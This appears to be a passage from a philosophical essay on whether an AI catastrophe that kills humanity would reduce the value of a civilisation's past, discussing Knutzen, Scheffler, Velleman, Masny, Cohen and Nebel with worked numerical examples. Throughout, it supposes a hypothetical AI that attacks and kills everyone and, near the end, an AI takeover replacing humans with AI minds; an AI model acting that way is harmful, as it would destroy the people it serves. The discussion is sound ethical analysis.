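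Knutzen distinguishes perpetuation-value, the good of keeping something going, from progress-value, the good of bringing a project closer to its goal. Merely finishing a project has no value, so a climber has a reason to reach the summit only if getting there would be worthwhile, perhaps because the climb would be a real accomplishment.

Progress-value isn't a kind of welfare. Knutzen thinks that a future in which people discover a single theory of all the physical forces would be more meaningful than one without the discovery, even if the discovery made nobody happier. Progress-value also has an upper limit, because a project can't progress any further once it is complete. And it depends on which projects people happen to have started. If humanity had never taken on any long projects, or had finished them all, extinction would do no damage of this kind. Knutzen accepts this consequence because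 there would be other reasons to regret extinction.

One worry is that this makes progress look pointless. Suppose people all over the world hold up lights in a pattern that would be beautiful from space, but nobody will ever see it and nobody enjoys taking part. There is no reason to do this, and someone might say the same about scientific progress that improves no one's life. Knutzen replies that scientists are pursuing something of real value, and that taking part in this gives meaning to people's lives. As Knutzen recognises, this reply is unlikely to persuade anyone who believes that only welfare matters.

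None of this implies that a project's completed parts lose value when the rest never gets done. Knutzen comes closest to that idea in a discussion of shared achievement. If a team wins a relay race that takes several lifetimes, the early runners share in the win, even though they died long before the finish. If AI kills everyone halfway through the race, the early runners will never have helped to win anything. But they never had a share in a victory to lose, and they ran just as well in either case.

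The value of the completed parts depends on the project. Someone who has learned why the tides rise and fall understands it whether or not physicists ever complete physics, but half a bridge is useless. An analyst who included the bridge's future traffic in the 100 units for the good century had already made a mistake before the attack, because that traffic was expected value and belonged with the 900. A civilisation that spent its last decades building for the distant future may therefore have realised less value than the amount of construction suggested. The attack makes this apparent, but it does not reduce anything that people had enjoyed.

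### What people would feel, and whether they would be right

A related argument starts from how people would react if they knew the world was going to end. In his lectures *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He asks his audience to suppose that they will live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few of us would be indifferent to this, even though we wouldn't be there to see it.

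Scheffler also thinks that many of our activities would come to matter less to us. We would see weaker reasons to pursue them, care less about how they went, and doubt more that they were worthwhile. Cancer research is a clear case, because a cure may take a very long time to find, and even one found tomorrow would benefit patients only for a short while. Scheffler expects the same of much political activism and many efforts to reform institutions or protect the environment. He admits that such conjectures are unreliable and that nobody can check them.

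In the asteroid case, some of our horror would be about friends and relatives who would die young. Scheffler's other case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, removes that complication. People have become infertile, and nobody has been born for more than twenty-five years. Everyone lives out a natural life, but no one will come after them. Scheffler, following James, thinks that people would still be deeply demoralised, and might even lose much of their pleasure in music, food and sex.

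The philosopher Mark Johnston, reviewing Scheffler's book in Boston Review, distinguishes three easily confused claims. The first is that things matter to us only if we believe that humanity will continue. The second is that we have good reason to care about things only if humanity really will continue. The third and most ambitious is that nothing really matters unless humanity has a future. Scheffler recognises that his predictions directly support only the first claim.

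Scheffler imagines that we have lost interest in our lives because there will be no later generations. A powerful being then offers either to give humanity a future again or to give us a drug that makes us believe, falsely, that it has one. The drug would make us care about our activities again, but Scheffler thinks we would regard it as the worse solution, because we would be mistaken to care.

The preference is plausible, but it doesn't show much about the worth of our activities, because anyone who wants humanity to survive has an obvious reason to choose the option in which it does. To isolate views about worth, we would have to ask people who didn't care about humanity's survival for its own sake, and it is hard to guess what they would choose.

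The good century is a better test, because nobody saw the attack coming. People worked, raised children and went to concerts with complete confidence in the future. No one became demoralised, so Scheffler's prediction about people's feelings gives us no reason to value the century at less than 100. If it was worth less, their activities must have had less value than they seemed to have, even though people experienced them just as they would have if no attack had been coming.

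A case in Timmerman's *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* makes it hard to believe that destruction makes past projects less worthwhile. An artist named Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by morning, and no photographs will be taken. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will still enjoy the sculpture as much as she expected, and Timmerman thinks it would be a mistake for her to value it less. He grants that reasonable people have different intuitions. Some may think that part of the point of sculpting is to carry on a tradition, and that Alice can no longer do this.

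The worth of cancer research, unlike that of the ice sculpture, depends on what happens later. If everyone dies next year, a researcher's work is less valuable than she expected, whether or not she ever finds out. But the missing value is future value, as with the surveyors' burnt map. Timmerman also doubts that most people's main projects depend on the future in this way. A nurse or a cook mostly works for people who are already alive.

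If people see the end coming, the estimate should count the effects of their reactions as it would any other effects. Suppose the civilisation discovers the AI's plans in year 80, can't stop them, and is so miserable for the last twenty years that each is worth only half a unit. The century is then worth 90. A warning could also do some good by giving people a chance to change course, which the cancer researcher who never learns the truth doesn't have. Timmerman argues that people could turn to other meaningful projects that didn't depend on later generations, and that this could make up for what they had lost.

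### Johnston's Ponzi scheme

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, a nine-year-old boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Johnston asks why the boy's reaction is funny when the end is billions of years away, but would seem reasonable if it were six months away. If our lives have value only because humanity has a future, it is hard to explain why the boy is wrong.

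Johnston first argues that if people spent the rest of history as docile food for aliens, that would be at least as demoralising as having no future. So anyone who thinks the value of our lives depends on the future should say it depends on a future in which some people live valuable lives.

That claim has the disastrous consequence that nobody's life has ever been valuable. Humanity will end one day, so there will be a last generation. No valuable lives will follow theirs, so their own lives aren't valuable. The generation before them is then followed only by lives that aren't valuable, so their lives aren't valuable either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, back to the first human beings. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones and fails when no more investors come.

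Johnston avoids this problem by denying that all value depends on the future. Eating with friends, playing games, raising children and enjoying music are good in themselves, and so is helping people who are in distress now. He thinks even the last humans could be thankful for all the good there had been.

This is convincing against the claim that everything depends on the future, but it leaves room for the claim that some things do. Suppose that each generation's life is worth 60 in itself, plus two-fifths of whatever the next generation's life is worth. The last generation gets 60. The one before it gets 60 + 0.4 × 60, which is 84. The two before that get 93.6 and about 97.4, and the figure approaches 100 as we go further back. If each life were worth zero in itself, every generation would get zero, as in the Ponzi scheme.

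On these invented numbers, four generations living through the good century would have about 84 per cent of the value they would have had with a very long future after them, so the century would be worth about 84 instead of 100. A partial dependence on the future is therefore coherent, and it would affect the last few generations most. But we still need a reason to believe in it, and Scheffler's cases don't provide one once we set aside the misery of people who know what is coming and the benefits later people would have received.

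### Achievements that come to nothing

Achievements may be a better candidate. Someone can do all the work and succeed, and then the AI can destroy the result without her ever knowing. In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford analyses an achievement as a difficult process by which a person competently brings about some product. Much of its value comes from the difficulty. Climbing a mountain can be a great achievement even if reaching the top is of no use to anyone.

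On an account like this, later destruction changes very little. If a researcher finds a cure for cancer on the last evening of the century, her work was just as difficult, and she still found the cure. Timmerman allows that cancer research might have some value in itself because it requires ingenuity, even if no patient benefits. The cure would have been a greater achievement if it had saved millions of people, but those lives are part of the lost future.

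The case is less clear when someone's goal was to create something lasting. An astronomer who set out to build an observatory succeeded on the day it opened. If she set out to found an observatory that people would use for centuries, and the AI destroyed it after ten years, she failed, even though she had died thinking she had succeeded. She may have had both goals. Most people never decide how long their work has to last to count as a success, so there may be no definite answer to how much of their achievement the AI destroyed.

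In *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* (2007), Douglas Portmore goes further and argues that it is good in itself for a person if her sacrifices are not wasted. Achieving a goal adds more to her life if she gave up a great deal for it than if she gave up little. If this still holds after she dies, later events can affect how well her life went. The AI's attack could then be bad for some of the dead, which Kaczmarek and Beard deny.

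The attack wouldn't be equally bad for all of them. The marsh workers' sacrifice had already kept people healthy for generations, so it had hardly been wasted. The attack would do more damage to people who spent the final years of the century working on a cure they never found, or who went without all their lives so that their great-grandchildren could settle another planet. The civilisation's ordinary pleasures, which nobody sacrificed anything for, would keep their full value.

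### What belongs in the sum

Suppose achievements account for 10 of the civilisation's 150 units of realised value. If the attack halves their value, realised value falls to 145. Portmore's idea could justify a reduction like this, and so would the idea that the value of past achievements depends partly on later generations. In either case, reducing all past value by a single percentage would be misleading, because the loss falls on particular lives and activities. Someone who rejects both ideas should leave the figure at 150.

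Knutzen's progress-value would instead be part of the remaining value, all of which the attack destroys. If completing physics would have been worth 20 units beyond its benefits to people's welfare, the remaining value is 920 instead of 900. The physics that people already understood keeps its value.

The debt that Kaczmarek and Beard describe concerns how people may treat those who made sacrifices for them, so it doesn't go in the sum. It can count against an action without making any past life worse. In Torres's case of the superintelligence that honestly persuades everyone to stop having children, nobody dies early, but if Kaczmarek and Beard are right, the last generation still wrongs its forebears. An analyst could try to capture this by giving the wrong its own negative value, dated to when people committed it, like the −5 for the deaths in the AI's attack. The value of the marsh workers'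 lives would stay the same. An asteroid that nobody could have stopped would cut off the benefits of their sacrifice just as completely, but no one would have wronged them.

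## The view that the order and ending of a history affects its value

Portmore's idea about sacrifices concerns how one part of a life relates to another. Many philosophers think such relations matter far beyond cases of sacrifice, so two lives with the same amount of good can differ in value because the good came in a different order. If this is also true of civilisations, we can't find the value of a history by adding up the value of its periods. What follows the good century could then affect the value of the whole history without reducing the good that people had during that century.

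### Lives that rise and lives that fall

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, asks us to compare two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and years of setbacks, and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by a disastrous middle age and a miserable old age. We can suppose that every moment in one life has an equally good counterpart in the other, so both contain the same sum of momentary well-being. Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is better. He claims only that this judgement is reasonable, not that it is correct, but it couldn't be reasonable if a life's value were just the sum of the value of its moments.

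He also argues against treating past happiness like money in the bank. If well-being simply added up, each good year would raise the lowest value to which a life could still fall. But nobody finishes the opening chapters of a biography thinking that the subject's first fifteen years have guaranteed some value that no later disaster can take away.

On the simplest view, once the civilisation has enjoyed 150 units, extinction can't leave it with less. Someone who holds that view can still explain why we hesitate over the biography, since most of the life is still to come and might be bad enough to outweigh the good start. Extinction leaves no later years, so Velleman's argument is weaker against the simplest view of extinction than against adding up the years of an unfinished life.

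Philosophers who prefer the rising life disagree about what makes it better. Michael Slote thinks that good things count for more when they come late in life. Frances Kamm thinks that an upward pattern is good in itself. Velleman doubts that timing alone matters so much. Suppose an aspiring politician can have ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties, and knows nothing else about the two careers. He probably won't care much which he gets, but he will care if he learns that the later success would be the culmination of a long struggle, while the earlier one would come just before a sudden fall.

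Velleman concludes that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. In one of his cases, ten unhappy years of marriage are followed by divorce and a happy second marriage. In another, the same ten years lead to happiness with the first spouse. The ten years are equally bad in both cases, but they are wasted in the first and help produce the later happiness in the second.

Velleman does not think that the later happiness makes the bad years any less bad to live through. Later events cannot alter how well off someone was on a given day, but they can change how much that day contributes to the value of the whole life, which he treats as a separate dimension of a person's welfare. An analyst who agreed with him would have no reason to reduce the figure for how well people fared during the good century. Any effect of the AI's attack would need a separate entry for the history as a whole.

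The idea that progress is itself a good predates this debate. The philosopher Franz Brentano called it the *bonum progressionis*, the good of progress. Roderick Chisholm, who developed Brentano's theory of value, distinguished an evil that a separate good merely outweighs from an evil that is "defeated" by its place in a larger good whole. Velleman makes a similar contrast between a person who learns from a misfortune and one who suffers the same misfortune and then reads an encyclopedia. Both may end up equally wise, but only the first person's misfortune contributed to that wisdom.

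### Improvement and Decline

In *The Shape of History*, Masny asks whether the order of good and bad periods affects the value of humanity's history. In a history he calls Improvement, people suffer hardship at first, have mixed fortunes in the middle and flourish at the end. In Decline, the same periods come in the opposite order. The two histories are equally long, and we can even suppose that the same people live in both, with the same levels of well-being but at different times. Many people think that Improvement is better, even though it contains nothing that Decline lacks.

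The puzzle doesn't depend on a particular theory of value. For concreteness, Masny counts equality, knowledge, art and biodiversity as well as people's well-being, but someone who counted only well-being would face it too. The puzzle also doesn't seem to come from our wish to have good times ahead of us, because people make the same judgement about civilisations that are long gone or on other planets.

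Masny thinks Slote's and Kamm's accounts fail when applied to history. He borrows a case from Johann Frick in which humans live like mayflies, each generation laying eggs and vanishing before the next one hatches. Suppose storms and earthquakes become rarer over time, through nobody's doing, so each generation has a better life than the last. Masny can't see why this history would be better than one in which the storms became more frequent. Or suppose a society's art, science and traditions stay the same for thousands of years, while its fruit and vegetables slowly get tastier. It doesn't seem to matter whether the tasty food comes in the first millennium or the second.

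Velleman's account avoids both results, because no generation of mayflies learns from another and nothing in the food case redeems an earlier struggle. Masny finds other problems with it. In one history, an unequal society becomes equal through a lucky discovery of resources. In another, an equal society loses its equality through neglect. In both, the changes are too slow for people to notice, and nobody learns anything or sees their efforts rewarded. Masny still thinks the second history is worse. He also doubts that lessons learned by some people can cancel the misfortunes of others. We have learned a good deal from centuries of racial and sexual discrimination, but that doesn't make up for what its victims suffered.

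Masny's own solution is that decline is bad when people fail to maintain valuable parts of their culture, such as their traditions, languages, works of art, shared projects or relations of equality. These failures are bad in themselves and usually happen more in declining histories than in rising ones, so Improvement is typically, but not always, better than Decline. Masny does not think that successful preservation is good in itself, because people would then have a reason to create valuable objects just to preserve them. His solution relies on conservatism about value, another of the five positions.

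One might object that some civilisations fall through bad luck, which seems tragic even though no one failed to preserve anything. Masny replies that real collapses usually involve negligence. He cites Easter Island, where he thinks rival tribes used up the timber building statues, though many archaeologists dispute that story. Masny accepts that if a decline was nobody's fault, it makes the history no worse than the same periods in reverse order. Some readers will find this harder to believe than the intuition he began with.

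### Extinction at the high point

Consider two short histories of three centuries each. The first has centuries worth 2, 4 and 6, and the second has centuries worth 6, 4 and 2. Both add up to 12. A simple way to give some weight to shape is to add half of the overall change, which is the value of the last century minus the value of the first:

value = sum + ½ × (last − first)

The rising history is then worth 14 and the falling one 10. This formula makes the consequences easy to see, but none of the philosophers above proposes it, and the fraction of a half is arbitrary.

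| Value of each century | Sum | With half the overall change added |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 12 | 14 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 20 | 23 |
| 2, 4, 6, 1 | 13 | 12.5 |

Suppose that everyone dies at the end of the century worth 6. The completed history still rises, so it keeps its 14 units. If the next century would have been worth 8, the loss is 9 units instead of the 8 that the simplest view would give. The extra unit is the value of the further rise that people would have achieved, so earlier centuries lose no value.

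If the next century would have been worth only 1, however, history is worth 14 if everyone dies and 12.5 if they survive. The formula therefore ranks extinction above another century of lives worth living, because that century would have been a decline after a long rise. Replacing the half with a smaller fraction would avoid this result here, but it would recur if the extra century were worth little enough.

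Someone who feels that the catastrophe must ruin the rising history might add a final period worth 0, to record the fall from 6 to nothing. The history becomes 2, 4, 6, 0, and its value drops from 14 to 11. But every history ends in extinction sooner or later, so the others need a final 0 too. The history that continued to 8 is then worth 19, and the loss from the catastrophe is 8, exactly as on the simplest view. The adjustment now depends only on how well each history began, so it no longer reflects the rise that people who hold this view care about.

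Slote's view has the stranger implication that an early extinction can make the last good century count for more than it would have if history had gone on. One version weights the early, middle and late centuries by 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which also gives 14 for the rising history and 10 for the falling one. In the rising history, the final century is worth 6 and contributes 9 units. If humanity survives for two more centuries, each also worth 6, and the same range of weights is spread over all five, the third century is now in the middle and contributes only 6.

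Velleman would reject all these sums. He thinks that no formula can derive a life's value from the amounts of well-being it contains and their order, because its value also depends on how the events are connected. On his view, some bad turns may be so bad that no amount of earlier happiness could compensate for them. He also compares choosing when to die to choosing how to end a story, and thinks a person might reasonably prefer to die now even if a few more good weeks were available.

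If we could judge a civilisation's history in the same way, it would matter how the good century ended. An asteroid would interrupt the story, whereas an AI that the civilisation had built, and to which it owed its prosperity, would make the same hundred years the story of a fatal mistake. This is perhaps the best argument that the way an AI catastrophe happens affects the value of what came before it. But a life belongs to someone, who can care how it goes as a whole, and it is doubtful that a history belongs to anyone in that sense. People who died peacefully in year forty had no fatal mistake in their own life stories, unless we include events sixty years after their deaths.

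Masny compares histories of equal length, so applying his account to extinction means extending it. If people carelessly let an AI destroy their culture, that would presumably be a very large failure to preserve it. He thinks such a failure is bad in proportion to the value of what people fail to keep, so it would be worse after a good century than after a poor one. But it would still be a separate bad event at the end, so an analyst would leave the good century's value at 6 units and subtract something for the failure.

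### Whether the order itself matters

When a life improves over time, the person has usually learned from early difficulties, and their efforts have paid off. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, asks what best explains why an upward slope matters. We may care about these connections between earlier and later events, and not about the slope. But Kamm thinks the upward direction is preferable even when nothing connects the bad times to the good ones, as when someone leaves a bad marriage and then wins the lottery. Velleman accepts that the connections are what matter, but thinks they explain why shape is important and don't give us a reason to dismiss it.

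If the connections between events are what matter, the AI's attack does less damage than one might expect, because it can't undo a connection between two events that have both already happened. The marsh workers' efforts, for example, had already succeeded.

We may also be counting the same feelings twice. A person in a rising life enjoys seeing their hopes come true and a person in a falling life regrets the loss of better days, but these feelings are part of how well off they are at the time, so the sums already include them. When we imagine two lives with equal sums, we may forget to give the person in the falling life enough extra happiness to make up for the regret. Velleman considers a similar suspicion, that people secretly assume the joys and miseries of later life to be more intense than those of youth. He doubts it, because people who prefer the rising life don't give that as their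 reason. This is weak evidence, since people often don't know what influences their judgements.

Masny's cases provide a better test because they remove hope and regret. The mayflies can neither remember an earlier generation nor look forward to a later one, and his preference for improvement disappears, as we would expect if those feelings had caused it. But nobody notices the slow loss of equality either, and he still prefers improvement in that case. If his reaction is widely shared, double counting can explain only part of what people think about declining histories.

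Levine, in *happiness over the course of life*, describes other ways to explain the preference away. We may be enjoying the happy ending as we would in a novel, or projecting onto other people the wish that our own best times are still to come, but neither would make anyone's life better.

Another technical problem with shape views is that their results can depend on how we divide time. If we split the centuries worth 2, 4 and 6 into half-centuries, the same history has periods worth 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. The sum is still 12, but the last period is now only 2 units better than the first, so the formula gives 13 instead of 14.

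A defender can fix this by comparing rates, such as value per century, instead of amounts. The history then rises from a rate of 2 to a rate of 6 however we divide it. But the rate at the final moment can be very unrepresentative. Suppose the rate falls to −10 per century on the last day, while the AI is killing everyone. That day subtracts only about 0.0003 units from the sum, but the overall change is now from 2 to −10, so the formula reduces the value of the whole history from 14 to about 6. Under Slote's weights, the same day would make practically no difference. A defender of the formula could instead use the average rate over the last ten or hundred years, but would have to justify the choice of period. Velleman's view avoids this problem because it is about events rather than periods, but it gives an analyst no number to enter.

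### The James Dean effect

Psychologists have found that people give endings great weight when they judge lives. *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports three studies in which participants rated the lives of fictional people. Participants preferred a wonderful life that ended abruptly to the same life with some mildly pleasant years added at the end. The psychologists called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at 24. Participants also rated a terrible life as more desirable when some bad but not terrible years were added at the end. The psychologists called this the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the Russian writer who survived the Soviet labour camps. Adding moderately intense years to the middle of a life had a weaker effect than adding them to the end.

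One of the fictional people was Jen, a woman who never married and had no children. According to LitCharts' *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a guide to Daniel Kahneman's book of that name, Jen was extremely happy all her life until she died instantly and painlessly in a car crash. Some participants read that she died at 30 and others that she died at 60. In another version she lived five more years, to 35 or 65, which were pleasant but less happy than the earlier ones. Margin Notes' *Life as a Story*, a summary of a chapter in the same book, reports that doubling Jen's life from 30 years to 60 made no difference to how desirable people found it. The five extra years lowered their ratings of the total happiness in her life.

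These last ratings must be mistaken, because five pleasant years can't reduce the total happiness in a life, though someone can reasonably hold that the life is better without a dull ending. The participants seem to have judged Jen's typical happiness, or her happiness at the end, and reported that as the total. If they did the same when rating how desirable her life was, those ratings are poor evidence that endings matter. The participants also ignored thirty very happy years. Anyone who judged humanity's history this way would see almost no difference between extinction now and extinction after another thousand good centuries.

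People make similar errors about pain. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson, Schreiber and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which participants judged series of discomfort ratings. They thought the series 2, 5, 8, 4 was much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it only added five minutes of discomfort. The average of the worst and last ratings predicted their judgements very well.

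The same rule, using the best moment instead of the worst, would score the history 2, 4, 6 at 6 and the history 6, 4, 2 at 4. Someone who judged by this rule would therefore prefer rising histories even if they had never thought about whether progress is good. This doesn't refute shape views, because a judgement that a crude rule produces can still be true, but a philosopher needs more than the bare intuition to defend them. The better arguments for shape views use more than that intuition, such as the difference between a loss that served some purpose and one that didn't.

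Direct replications of the Jen study are hard to find, and tests of related effects have had mixed results. An earlier study had found that children were less happy with a chocolate bar and some bubblegum than with the chocolate bar alone. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, ran three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. They gave people a Mars bar, a lollipop or both. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.72 for the Mars bar alone and 5.76 for a Mars bar followed by a lollipop, so ending with the less desirable sweet didn't lower the rating. Receiving sweets is very different from judging a whole life, so this is weak evidence about Jen, but it suggests that people don't always rate a good experience lower when it has a weaker ending.

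*Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* (Rozin and Stellar, 2009) comes closer to the case of the destroyed century, because the decisive event in its stories happens after the person has died. Sixty-eight students rated short life stories on a scale from 0 to 100. In one story, Alex discovers a drug at 35 that cures a painful disease, and is praised for it until he dies at 75. The students gave his life an average of 86.0 for goodness. When the story added that the drug was found after his death to cause birth defects and to have done more harm than good, the average fell to 57.9, below the 68.1 they gave to an ordinary man who raised a family and liked fly-fishing. In another story, José, a political activist, spends his last forty years in a terrible prison. His life scored 24.6, or 46.1 when the story added that his country honoured him as a hero after he died.

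A separate group rated how engaging each life would be as a book or film. Across all the stories, these ratings had almost no correlation with how good the students thought the lives were, so the students weren't simply rewarding a good story. More religious students also weren't noticeably more influenced by what happened after death.

Some of the change in Alex's score is easy to justify, since his drug was harming people all along and the students only learned of it later. But they also lowered their rating of the happiness in his life from 84.8 to 71.7, even though he enjoyed the same forty years of praise in both versions and never heard about the birth defects. Rozin and Stellar suggest that the students may have let their new opinion of his life influence their answer about his happiness, or found it hard to set aside something they knew and he didn't. People who look back on the good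 century knowing how it ended may well make the same mistake.

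## The view that existing valuable things should be kept

Masny's explanation of why decline is bad assumes that people should look after the valuable things they already have. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping something valuable even when something more valuable could take its place, though he accepts that a large enough improvement can justify a replacement. He isn't defending conservative political parties. If he is right, a catastrophe that ends a civilisation may cause a loss that the example's 50, 100 and 900 units don't include.

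### The statue and the beauty in it

Suppose a museum can acquire a somewhat better statue only by melting down a fine one it owns. A director who cares only about how much beauty the museum contains will do it happily. Cohen thinks such a director mistreats the old statue, as if it had only been a container for aesthetic value. Someone who values the statue itself has reason to regret its destruction, even though the museum gains more beauty than it loses.

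In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) compares this kind of valuing to love. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children. The new children may be just as good as the first ones, but Job still has reason to wish that his first family had lived.

Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of that name, expresses the bias as a condition. Let x be the intrinsic value of the existing thing and y the intrinsic value of its replacement. Write Δ(x) for the extra weight that the existing thing has as the particular thing it is. Replacing it is justified only if

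y − x > Δ(x)

If the old statue is worth 10 and its extra weight is 3, the new one must be worth more than 13 to justify the replacement. Cohen admits that this makes conservatism "an expensive taste", because conservatives give up some value to keep things that have value.

The new statue will also have extra weight once it exists, and this causes a difficulty. If the director can choose between replacements worth 12 and 14, she should choose the one worth 14. But if she mistakenly chooses the one worth 12, she should then keep it, because only a statue worth more than 15 could justify another exchange. Bader finds it strange that her mistake should leave her with nothing to correct. A conservative may find it less strange, since parents who should have waited a year before having a child don't have to wish they had a different child now.

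Cohen also doesn't discuss whether there is a corresponding reason to destroy bad things. Bader shows that if there is, a series of apparent improvements can make things worse. Suppose a corrupt institution is worth −10 and counts for an extra −3 because it already exists, making −13. Replacing it with one worth −12 looks like an improvement, but once the new institution exists it counts as −15, so replacing it with one worth −14 looks like an improvement too. A conservative can avoid this by applying the bias only to good things, but would have to explain why bad things should be treated differently.

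Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, accepts that we should care about valuable things and not just about their value, but he doesn't think it follows that we should keep them. A pleasant sensation is good for its own sake, but nobody has reason to keep it when a more pleasant one is available. His own explanation for why we should keep some things is that they are worth caring about for their own sake, and that events can be good or bad for them. Ending a friendship is bad for that friendship, but a friendship that never begins is not worse off, so we can have reason to keep one without having a matching reason to start another. This explanation is easier to accept for people than for friendships or statues, and Nebel allows that reasonable people may disagree about how far it extends.

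### What an AI catastrophe would end

The people alive at the end of the good century have the clearest claim to be kept. If the AI killed ten billion people and created ten billion equally happy ones the next morning, total happiness would hardly change, but a conservative would count ten billion losses. Most other moral views also condemn the killing, so conservatism differs from them more over languages, institutions and works of art.

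The AI's attack would affect these in different ways. When the last speakers of a language die, only recordings of it may survive. Universities and orchestras would end with their members, whereas paintings could remain undamaged in empty galleries. The size of the loss therefore depends on what the AI leaves intact as well as on how many people it kills.

The size of the loss also depends on why people should keep existing valuable things. Scheffler thinks we have reason to preserve the valuable things that we ourselves value. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from the fact that losing something we are attached to is painful. If the AI killed everyone instantly, nobody would be left to feel that pain, so Quigley's reason would add little to the loss. It would add much more if people watched their culture disappear over several decades. Nebel thinks we also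 have reason to preserve distant planets and untouched wilderness that nobody has ever seen. If so, attachment can't be the whole explanation.

Some of Cohen's cases may not require a bias. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that an old object has a history its replacement lacks, and that historical significance may be valuable for its own sake. The old statue might then be more valuable than the new one. An analyst who took this approach would count the statue's history as part of its value and could leave out Δ.

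### Humanity as something to keep

Billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. Mogensen observes that the main difference if humanity continues seems to be that other people will survive them. One explanation of why this matters is that many more good lives can follow. Another is that humanity is itself valuable and people should conserve it.

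*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) develops the idea that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, as great works of art do. The appropriate response to this value is to try to sustain humanity, which doesn't require making it as large as possible. Someone who values tigers as a species wants tigers to continue to exist, but needn't want as many as the forests can hold. So a person can believe that adding one more happy life doesn't in itself make the world better, and still think that human extinction would be terrible.

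Fanciullo objects that giving survival a value of its own could make a future of bad lives better than extinction, and this objection applies here too. Nebel's version of conservatism offers a way to avoid it, because it gives us reason to keep a thing only when continuing to exist would be good for that thing. A future in which most lives weren't worth living would hardly be good for humanity. Fanciullo might call this restriction arbitrary, but Nebel already needs it to explain why we shouldn't preserve a chalk drawing on a pavement for ever.

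### A further loss that leaves the past alone

A conservative can mourn the destroyed civilisation as people might mourn the burnt concert hall, without valuing the concerts they heard there any less. The good century still counts for its full 100 units, and the destruction of what people built or cared for during it is a separate loss.

Write K for the size of that loss. It covers only what an equally good replacement could not make up, since the 900 units already include the usefulness of those things to later people. If K is 60, the attack costs 960 units instead of 900. With a 20 per cent risk, the expected value of the fast roll-out is

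R + I + (1 − p)F − pK = 50 + 100 + 720 − 12 = 858

An AI can't destroy pleasures that are over by the time it attacks, so extra enjoyment doesn't increase K. In this example, an analyst would get the same total by assuming that a catastrophe cancels 40 per cent of the 150 units of realised value. But if people had enjoyed the century twice as much, without creating anything more that was worth keeping, realised value would be 250. Cancelling 40 per cent of it would remove 100 units, while K would still be 60.

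K must also measure the loss from things ending too early. If it were a fixed loss for the end of humanity, every history would include it sooner or later, and preventing the AI's attack would avoid none of it. Bader says it is unclear whether Cohen would want us to delay an inevitable replacement. According to Nebel, cutting a song short may be bad for the song, while letting it finish is not, and a friendship can be better for lasting longer. A song's composer chose its ending, but it is hard to say what would count as the proper end of a language or of humanity. Anyone estimating K must therefore decide how long these things should have lasted. The formula also assumes that nothing valuable ends too early if the AI stays benign.

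K may not belong in the sum at all. Bader thinks it more promising to say that existing things have a status we must respect than to give them extra value. An analyst could then treat their destruction as a wrong, like wasting the marsh workers' sacrifice. Nebel replies that doing what we have reason to do can itself make an outcome better. In his example, someone could save two drowning strangers by taking a lifebuoy from their own mother, who would then drown. Nebel thinks the world may be better overall if the mother keeps the lifebuoy, because her child acts rightly, even though one more person dies. If keeping things adds value only in this way, K depends on what people did. Careless developers who let an AI destroy everything would have failed to preserve it, but nobody would have failed if an unstoppable asteroid had done the same damage.

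### Whether conservatism is only a bias

In experiments, people are more likely to choose an option when researchers describe it as the existing arrangement. Psychologists and economists call this status quo bias, and many regard it as irrational. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that Cohen's principle turns this bias into a theory, but grants that the principle is extremely intuitive.

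Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The reversal test*, suggest a way to detect status quo bias, which they apply to technology for increasing human intelligence. If someone opposes making people more intelligent, we should ask whether they would like people to be less intelligent. If they oppose that too, they apparently think the present level is better than a slightly higher or lower one, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Unless they can explain why, we have reason to suspect bias. A good explanation might be that the change would be very expensive or disruptive, or that nobody knows what the alternative would be like.

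Nebel thinks conservatism can provide another explanation, which is that a large change in either direction might destroy existing ways of life that people have reason to keep. He calls this only a partial rescue, because greater intelligence might bring benefits that outweigh that reason. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, also find no sweeping objection to enhancement in Cohen's view, and think it may even support enhancements that preserve valuable human features.

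This won't satisfy critics who think "it already exists" is the kind of bad reason the test is supposed to expose. But conservatives don't favour keeping everything that exists. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without cost or confusion. Many people would see no reason to keep driving on the left. If they would still refuse to exchange a cathedral for a slightly better one, they are responding to more than the fact that it already exists. They may just be more attached to cathedrals. The unseen planets are a better test because nobody is attached to them, though some readers may find that the intuition weakens there as well.

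### When AIs take humanity's place

Suppose the AI kills everyone and then creates a civilisation of conscious AIs who flourish for as long as humanity would have. Their lives are worth 880 units in total, compared with the 900 that people would have produced. Greaves allows that an AI takeover need not be an existential catastrophe if it leads to large numbers of beings with high welfare. Even an AI that felt nothing could bring this about by creating beings that can feel.

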